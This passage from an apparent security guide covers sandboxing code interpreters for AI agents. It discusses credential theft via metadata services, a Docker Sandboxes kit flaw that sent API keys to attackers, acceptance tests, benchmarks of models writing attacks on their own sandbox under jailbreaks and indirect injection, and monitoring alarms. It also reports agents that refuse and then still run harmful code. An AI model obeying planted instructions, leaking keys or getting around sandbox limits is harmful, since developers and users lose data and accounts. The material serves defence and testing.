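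Hostile code can misuse a key during the session or send a copy to an attacker, who may keep using it long after the provider has destroyed the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 Docker images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Thieves also emptied the accounts behind the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, in one case about a month after the last image appeared.

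In the second round, the researchers restricted what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do. Nobody used a restricted key to run a model. This suggests that limiting a key's permissions reduces the damage from a theft. However, these thieves wanted free computing, and someone attacking a particular company might still find a use for a restricted key.

### Where keys enter

Keys usually get into a sandbox because a developer put them there for convenience.

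| Where the key is | Why it is there | How hostile code gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Many libraries look for their key there | Prints its own settings |
| Mounted file | The shared folder includes a settings file | Opens the file |
| Sandbox image | Someone left the key behind when building the image | Searches the disk |
| Metadata service | The cloud provider gives the machine access to other services | Requests a local address |
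| The model's instructions | A developer pasted the key into the prompt | Needs no code, since the model can repeat it |

An earlier analysis cited by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis found secrets in 8.5% of more than 300,000 Docker images, so a provider should search its own image for secrets before using it.

### AgentCore's default role

Programs in Amazon's cloud, AWS, usually get access to other services through a role, a named set of permissions. AWS issues temporary keys to whatever runs under the role, so developers don't have to store permanent ones. Customers choose the role for AgentCore's interpreter, which leaked data through name lookups until April 2026.

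AWS offers a starter toolkit with a default role. BeyondTrust found that this role gave read access to every S3 storage bucket in the customer's account and every secret in Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys. It also gave full access to DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Other developers' open-source examples used the same role.

The design of AgentCore makes this mistake easy. Its Gateway component, which connects agents to tools, may need to fetch a stored password, but the interpreter doesn't. Each role lists which service may use it, and AWS has a single service name for all of AgentCore, so a role written for Gateway also works for the interpreter.

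An attacker with access to the stored secrets can use them to log in to the systems they belong to, including any outside AWS. Unit 42 warns that weak default permissions can also help an attacker compromise other AgentCore agents in the same account.

### Fetching the role's keys from the metadata service

Code in the interpreter can get the role's keys from the metadata service, a local address where a cloud machine can fetch its own settings and temporary credentials. According to BeyondTrust, Sonrai Security had already used this service to steal credentials from AgentCore's interpreter. Unit 42 found that one ordinary web request from inside the microVM returned the keys.

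The service has two versions. In the first, a program asks for the keys and receives them. In the second, it must request a session token and then include it when asking for the keys.

The second version protects against server-side request forgery, an attack in which someone tricks a web application into fetching an address of their choice. The attacker often controls only the address, so they can't send the special request for a token or attach the token to the next request. But code in an interpreter can easily make both requests.

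Unit 42 therefore doesn't consider the missing token a vulnerability in the interpreter. It was a serious weakness in Runtime, the part of AgentCore that runs the agent's program. Outsiders aren't supposed to run code there, but a single server-side request forgery flaw in the agent could have exposed the agent's credentials to them.

AWS made the second version the default on 14 February 2026. All agents deployed since then accept only that version, and customers can turn off the first version on older agents. Interpreters also accept only the second version in accounts that had never used these microVMs, but they appear to accept both by default in older accounts.

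A provider can protect an interpreter better by blocking the metadata address completely. When Pluto Security tried to contact that address from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's network silently dropped the traffic. If AWS did the same, it would need another way to give the interpreter its role, because customers wanted code in Sandbox mode to be able to use S3.

### One folder instead of the whole account

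None of AWS's changes narrows the role's permissions, so the customer has to do it. They should create a separate role for the interpreter and grant it only the permissions the task requires (the principle of least privilege).

Branch managers at a bakery chain might use an assistant to analyze their sales. For branch 12, the assistant's code has to read reports stored in one folder of an S3 bucket. The role can permit only reading files whose names begin with that folder's path. The table shows what an attacker gains by taking over the code.

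| What the attacker wants | Starter toolkit's default role | Role that can only read the branch's folder |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 12's sales reports | Can read them | Can read them |
| Other files in the company's storage | Can read all of them | No access |
| Customer records in DynamoDB | Can read, change and delete them | No access |
| Stored passwords and keys | Can read all of them | No access |
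| Systems outside AWS | Can enter those whose passwords are stored | No access |
| Access after the role's temporary keys expire | Stolen passwords work until someone changes them | None |

A role restricted to one folder limits a successful attack to the files the task needed anyway. That folder must belong to one user or group that may see all of it. If a company's branches share an interpreter whose role covers every folder, an instruction planted in one branch's spreadsheet can expose the other branches' sales data.

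A narrow role doesn't stop code from sending the reports to an attacker's S3 bucket, because hostile code can contain the attacker's key, as in Rehberger's attack on Claude. The customer still has to restrict outgoing traffic.

AWS protected its own logs much better. The log-upload address that Unit 42 found in the microVM was a pre-signed URL, which contains its own permission. It allowed uploads to only one location, so an attacker who stole it would gain little. Developers can also use a pre-signed URL to let code fetch a single report without giving it a role. If users upload all the files themselves, the interpreter needs no access to cloud storage.

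### A proxy that adds the key

Some tasks require a service that accepts only a powerful key. The provider can then keep the key outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to approved requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer:

1. The developer stores the key on the host, usually in the operating system's password store. The sandbox receives only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed".
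2. A program in the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder where the key belongs.
3. The proxy on the host checks whether the request is going to a service that should receive this key.
4. If it is, and the connection uses HTTPS, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. It never adds a key to an unencrypted request.

Claude Managed Agents uses a similar arrangement for connections to outside tools. The developer stores the tokens in a vault that never returns them, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the right token for each server. Pluto Security calls this the platform's strongest security property, because an attacker who completely controls Claude's reasoning can't steal a token that never enters the sandbox.

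The protection covers only credentials in the vault. Pluto Security confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and its own instructions, so a key in any of those places is still easy to steal.

The sandbox has to hold its token for Anthropic's network proxy, but the proxy rejected the token when Pluto Security tried it from another container. Tying a credential to one sandbox is a good precaution when the provider can't keep the credential out of the sandbox.

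A service's reply may also contain the real key, for example when an error message repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for keys that developers set up themselves and masks any it finds, including those in common encodings such as base64. Docker warns that the proxy can miss a key if a service splits it across several fields. People who write an agent configuration can also choose to send login tokens into the sandbox, which removes much of the protection.

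A developer can set Docker to run a command on the host whenever it needs a key. If the program that the command runs is in a folder the sandbox can write to, hostile code in the sandbox can replace that program, and Docker will then run the replacement on the host. Docker therefore tells developers to keep such programs outside shared folders.

### Using a key without having it

The proxy prevents theft of the key, but hostile code can still misuse the key while the session runs. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer's GitHub token never appears in plain text in the sandbox. Yet the agent can open issues, comment on other people's changes and propose its own, as Docker intends. A planted instruction can make the agent do these things for an attacker, and GitHub will record the developer as the author.

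SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their code, have the same limitation. By default, Docker lets programs in the sandbox have the host sign data with the developer's key, though they can't read or copy the key. Hostile code could therefore add a hidden flaw to a project and sign the change in the developer's name, and the flaw would remain in the project after the session ends.

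An attacker who can use a key only through the proxy may still be able to steal a new one. Some services let the holder of a sufficiently powerful key create more keys. If the proxy adds such a key to the code's request, the service may return a new key in its reply. Scanning the reply for the original key won't detect the new one, which the attacker can use from anywhere.

The stored key therefore needs narrow permissions, just as a cloud role does. For an agent that only reads one GitHub project, the developer should create a token that can read that project and do nothing else. The proxy can also allow only certain kinds of request, and the service can cap spending on the key. In Docker Sandboxes, a stored key is available to every sandbox on the computer by default, so the developer should restrict it to the sandbox that needs it.

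### The changed kit in Docker Sandboxes

A proxy that adds credentials must also restrict where it sends the key. On 30 November 2026, Docker patched a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, that let an attacker receive real keys without entering the host. Peyton Kennedy discovered the flaw and described it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

The attack used a kit, a packaged configuration for an agent that anyone can publish. When a developer first ran someone else's kit, Docker Sandboxes prompted them to allow or deny it the use of a credential, such as their Anthropic key. It recorded the answer and the domains that could receive the key. On later runs it checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not the recorded domains.

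An attacker could publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it, and then release an update that set the attacker's server as the key's destination. The next time a developer ran the kit, the proxy sent the real key to that server without requiring new approval. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, reports that the approval also wasn't tied to a particular kit or version.

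The developer would have had trouble noticing the theft afterwards. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the logs didn't record the proxy adding a key to the request, so the request looked like legitimate traffic.

The flaw affected all 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. PCQuest reports that Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key and that the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks. Because the logs are incomplete, this is only weak evidence that there were none. A developer who ran other people's kits on an affected version should replace the keys those kits could use and check the accounts for unexpected charges.

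Version 0.55.0 checks the destination each time it adds a key, using separate lists of approved domains for API keys and login tokens. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, it also ignores any approval that lists no destination. Docker had applied a similar rule four weeks earlier to keys that developers set up themselves. According to the release notes from Docker (2026), since version 0.51.0 the proxy inserts such a key only if it has a destination.

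Version 0.51.0 also fixed an earlier flaw Kennedy had found in the command for copying files between the host and the sandbox. An agent could plant a link that made the command read or overwrite files outside the permitted folders, including SSH keys and cloud credentials on the host. Keeping keys on the host therefore protects them only if every tool that moves data between the host and the sandbox enforces that boundary.

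A provider that builds its own proxy should tie each approval to the key, the exact destination and the version of the configuration that requested it, and ask for approval again if any of these changes. The log should record which key the proxy used, for which sandbox and at which address, but never the key itself. After an attack, the provider can use this log to tell a customer which keys to replace.

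## Testing the sandbox and the model

People got around the restrictions that AWS's Sandbox mode, Claude's list of approved domains and Docker's approval prompt were supposed to enforce. A provider can find such flaws by attacking its own sandbox before customers use it.

The tester should send the test code straight to the sandbox instead of asking a model to write it. A model may refuse or write something slightly different, and the result then doesn't show how the sandbox handles the intended code. Separate tests should measure whether models refuse harmful requests.

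### An acceptance test

The checks below suit an interpreter that analyzes uploaded files and may contact a few approved services. The tester needs two user accounts, a domain with its own name server, a spare account at each approved service, and access to the host. A customer without access to the host can still run the first four checks.

| Check | Safe result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file with a random marker in one session and search for it in another | The second session can't find it | The marker turns up |
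| Look up a name under the tester's own domain | Nothing reaches the domain's name server | The server records the name, even if the command failed |
| Request the cloud's metadata address | No answer | Any answer, above all one with credentials |
| Upload a harmless file to an approved service with the spare account's key | The proxy rejects the request | The file appears in the spare account |
| Start a background process, then end the session | The host finds no process from that session | The process is still running |
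| Run an endless loop in many threads | Processor use stays at the cap, and the outside timer ends the loop | The loop outlives the timer, or a neighbouring session slows down |
| Use more memory than the cap allows | The kernel kills processes in this sandbox only | Another session loses a process, or the host starts to swap |
| Fill the disk, first with one large file and then with empty ones | The sandbox reports a full disk | The host's own disk fills up |
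| Start more processes than the cap allows | The kernel refuses the extra ones | The host's process count keeps rising |
| Print text without stopping | The server stops reading at a fixed length | The server's memory use keeps growing |

The tester should run the resource checks on a test host, with an ordinary session running beside the one that tries to exceed the limits. The tester should test one limit at a time, because a program that runs out of memory may die before it reaches the process limit.

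The tester should try the marked file between two users, between two assistants that belong to one user, and between one user's sessions before and after deleting a sandbox. The tester should also leave a marker in any service that several sandboxes can reach, such as a package server. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, one shared piece of infrastructure was both a channel between the sandboxes and the way out of them.

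*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work over several sessions, reports a small acceptance test of this kind. The researchers planted a marked file and ran three tests from the host, which showed that the agent couldn't read the file or see the reference solutions but could still do its work. They had added isolation after an audit invalidated their first run, which had none. The test covered only files, because the container needed a network connection to reach its model, and the paper makes no claim about the network.

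If isolation isn't available, the benchmark's software records a failure instead of running the agent without it. A provider can check for the same behaviour by switching off gVisor or the microVM on a test host and confirming that no session starts.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. A container vulnerable to Copy Fail could have passed every check in the table the day before researchers disclosed the flaw. Container-escape benchmarks also test for known kernel flaws and misconfigurations, but they can't test for flaws that nobody has found yet.

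### Why the check has to observe from outside

In the AgentCore tests, a command failed inside the sandbox, but its name lookup had already left the sandbox. The failed command gave no sign of this, because code inside a sandbox receives only what comes back to it. BeyondTrust noticed the lookup because it was running Interactsh, a tool that gives the tester a unique domain name and displays every lookup of it. Nobody else knew the name, so the lookup could only have come from the test.

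A lack of lookups at the server is also ambiguous, since the lookup command may be missing from the sandbox or the server may be down. The tester should therefore run the same command on an ordinary machine just before and after the test. If those lookups don't arrive either, the test is inconclusive. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, never counts an inconclusive result as a pass or a fail.

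Their work also shows how easily a check for a seccomp filter can mislead. A tester can run this check by querying the host's kernel about the program that runs the sandbox. For Arrakis, a product built on Cloud Hypervisor, the query showed no filter on the program's main thread but one on each of the other 32 threads. A tester who had looked only at the main thread would have put Arrakis in the wrong group.

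For the same reason, the tester should try each forbidden action in more than one way. A lookup can go through Python, through a shell command or directly to a resolver whose address the code already contains. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) similarly advises developers of coding agents to test other paths to a protected operation and to judge a restriction by what an attack achieves. The researchers checked 40 products for ten security mechanisms each. In 112 of the 400 cases, they couldn't establish whether the mechanism existed.

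Hostile code can also tamper with the evidence while the tester examines it. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can build biological AI tools, ends the agent's background processes before evaluating its work, because a leftover process could keep changing the result. It also compares fingerprints of the submitted files before and after the evaluation. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) includes a checklist that recommends running the checking program outside the agent's container and copying files out before inspecting them.

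### SandboxEval's 51 checks

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of checks, written in Python, that test the environment rather than the model. Each script attempts something that malicious code might do. Of the 51 checks, 19 try to read details of the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk, becoming root or shutting the machine down.

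The researchers ran the checks on Dyff, their institute's platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor as an ordinary user, with resource limits and a network policy that blocks almost all traffic. Every attempt at outside contact failed, including name lookups and uploads to Amazon's and Google's cloud storage with credentials supplied in advance. The same attempts all succeeded on a research laptop without a sandbox, as did the script for shutting down the machine.

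The most useful finding on Dyff was a list of environment variables that the code could read, some of which held keys and network addresses. The researchers then reviewed whether the container needed these variables. Other findings were less serious than they looked. The scripts counted 5,901 writable files, but the only writable directories were the temporary folder /tmp and the virtual folder /proc, so someone who knows the system has to interpret such a list.

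The results for dangerous operations are weaker evidence. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues didn't carry out many of these operations and instead inferred the outcome from access rights or from a milder action. For instance, if a script could write to a folder, they noted a risk that it could fill the disk, but this can't show whether a disk quota works.

SandboxEval also measures most results from inside the sandbox. It counts a check as "denied" if the code doesn't return the expected result, so the failed web request in the AgentCore tests would have counted too. Its check of name lookups would probably have caught the DNS leak in those tests, because AgentCore's resolver returned answers. That check would miss a resolver that forwards lookups but doesn't return the answers. The suite also has no checks for a second session, the metadata address or a leftover process, so it can't replace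 the table above.

### Whether models agree to attack their interpreter

Other tests measure whether a model will write code that attacks its own interpreter. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, included 500 requests for such attacks. They covered escaping the container, gaining higher privileges, attacking other systems from the sandbox, keeping malware running, and deceiving people, for example with phishing emails. The models complied with 35% of the requests on average. A second model judged the answers without running any code, so some of the attacks it counted might not have worked.

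Three months later, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models with the same prompts. Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, complied with 1% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with 0.8%. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests and answers, reduced Llama's rate to zero. But the researchers sent each request as a single, undisguised prompt, whereas a real attacker would disguise requests and rework any that were refused.

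*Breaking the Code* (2025) tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, on seven models with coding tools. When the models started with an empty folder, they complied in 61% of cases, and 27% of the attempts produced a malicious program that ran from start to finish. Running a model as an agent, rather than alone, made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often, because planning and tool use led it to reverse some of its initial refusals. The studies that found 1% and 61% used different models and prompts, and compliance rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries, so the difference doesn't mean that models became less safe after 2024.

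CIBER, published in February 2026, ran six models in two open-source interpreters. Ba and colleagues used 25 risky scenarios and repeated each 30 times for every combination of model, attack method and wording. Their program checked the container for changed files and new processes. It counted an attack as successful if the harm had occurred, regardless of what the model wrote, because an agent may apologize, refuse and still run the code.

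The table shows how often each method succeeded and what power the attacker needs.

| Method | What the attacker must be able to do | Code described in prose | Plain instruction | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Send the model a message | 75.5% | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Indirect injection | Replace the model's program or a tool's output | 75.9% | 71.7% | 64.2% |
| False history | Insert invented messages into the conversation | 75.4% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
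| Backdoor | Change the developer's instructions to the model | 23.3% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 55.6% | 48.4% |

Anyone with an account can make direct requests, but the other attacks require more access, and replacing the model's program bypasses the model's judgement altogether. Wording has an effect even without that extra access. For direct requests alone, the gap between described code and finished code is 21 percentage points, compared with 14 on average.

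An attack can also succeed in CIBER without escaping the sandbox. One scenario only involves listing the files in a folder, which ChatGPT's users are allowed to do in their own sandboxes.

OpenCodeInterpreter checks code for forbidden operations before running it, while OpenInterpreter relies on the model to refuse. This difference mattered less than might be expected. When GPT-3.5 Turbo ran in both with plain instructions, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time in OpenCodeInterpreter and 63.2% in OpenInterpreter. Attacks succeeded least often, 48.0% of the time, against the newest model, GPT-5-mini, even though it ran in OpenInterpreter, but it still refused fewer than a quarter of them.

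### What a refusal adds

Wan and colleagues give two reasons to train models to refuse attacks on the sandbox. Refusals slow attackers down, because they have to find another wording, and can alert the provider to the attempt. For example, an account with ten refused requests to become root deserves review, especially if the next request succeeds.

A drawback of this protection is that models also refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. When Bhatt and colleagues asked models legitimate questions about computer security, several refused fewer than 15%, but one version of Meta's CodeLlama refused 70%. In a similar test a few months later, Llama Guard blocked 2% of harmless requests when it screened only the model's answers and 10% when it screened users' messages as well.

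Even a perfect score wouldn't certify the sandbox. Suppose a model refuses all 500 prompts in a test. If the prompts are a random sample of the attacks it will face, statistics still allow, with 95% confidence, a true compliance rate of up to about

3 / 500 = 0.6%.

At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so the score is even less useful for predicting their success.

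Some hostile code never passes through the model. A malicious package runs when Python imports it, and Check Point's researchers used DNS lookups to send commands into ChatGPT's container, bypassing the model. A network block works the same way regardless of who wrote the code or how they worded the request. Wan and colleagues expect attackers to get past both the model's training and Llama Guard, and they put the sandbox first.

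### Logs and alarms

Once the service is running, the provider has to do its logging outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't edit the logs. Every entry needs the session's identifier so an investigator can trace a strange lookup to the document that caused it.

| What to log | When to raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| Name lookups and attempted connections | Many random-looking names under one domain, or any request to a blocked metadata address |
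| Requests through the proxy, with the account, function and size but never the key | A key from a foreign account, or a stored key going to a new destination |
| The start and end of each session and its processes | A process that outlives its session |
| Resource limits that a session reaches | One account reaching them in many sessions, or a sudden rise in spending |
| Programs and connections on the host | Anything the host doesn't need for its work |
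| The model's refusals | Repeated refusals followed by a similar program that runs |

The best alarms respond to events that ordinary code almost never causes. Alarms based on suspicious text work less well because attacks are rare. Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta released with CYBERSECEVAL 3, detected 71.4% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If users upload 100,000 documents a day and ten contain planted instructions, the filter flags about seven of those ten and about 1,000 harmless documents, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A provider could use such a flag to restrict the session's network access automatically, but its staff couldn't investigate every flag.

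In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test of whether agents can develop other agents, a proxy logs the agents' calls to language models and enforces a quota. Afterwards, another AI agent searches the logs and the submitted code for unauthorized network requests and attempts to avoid the proxy. Such a review may find a pattern that no single alarm covers, but it happens too late to stop data from leaving the sandbox.

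The provider should decide in advance which alarms end a session automatically and who can shut down the whole service at night, because an alarm is useful only if it leads to action. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, OpenAI reports that it detected unauthorized internet access as early as late May, weeks before the July incident.

Providers also have to keep logs long enough to check whether a flaw was used before it was fixed. AgentCore leaked name lookups for more than seven months after the first report. A provider that deletes its lookup records after 30 days couldn't tell customers whether anyone had used such a flaw in the first six months. But keeping logs longer also increases the damage if someone steals them.

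### When to repeat the tests

The provider should repeat the acceptance test after any change to the kernel, the runtime, the sandbox image, the network rules or the proxy. AWS withdrew its first fix for the AgentCore leak within weeks, so a customer who tested while the fix was in place might have found the leak closed and kept relying on that result after it was out of date. The network and session checks take little time, so the provider can run them every day in a real sandbox and leave the resource checks for new releases.

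A sandbox can also become less safe without any change, as researchers find flaws in the version it uses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public, if the finder had told them in advance. Products built on that software were sometimes more than 471 days behind. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B still used by default a Firecracker release that E2B had adopted 399 days earlier. The provider should therefore check its installed versions against new security advisories every day, and test again after each update.

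Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't determine which Firecracker version E2B's own cloud service used. Customers of a hosted service often can't see when the software version changes, so they need their own schedule for checks that don't require host access. BeyondTrust advises AWS customers to list all their interpreters, with the network mode and permissions of each. Customers can then test every combination on the list, since a result from one network mode doesn't apply to another. BeyondTrust has also published its AgentCore test code, which other testers can adapt.
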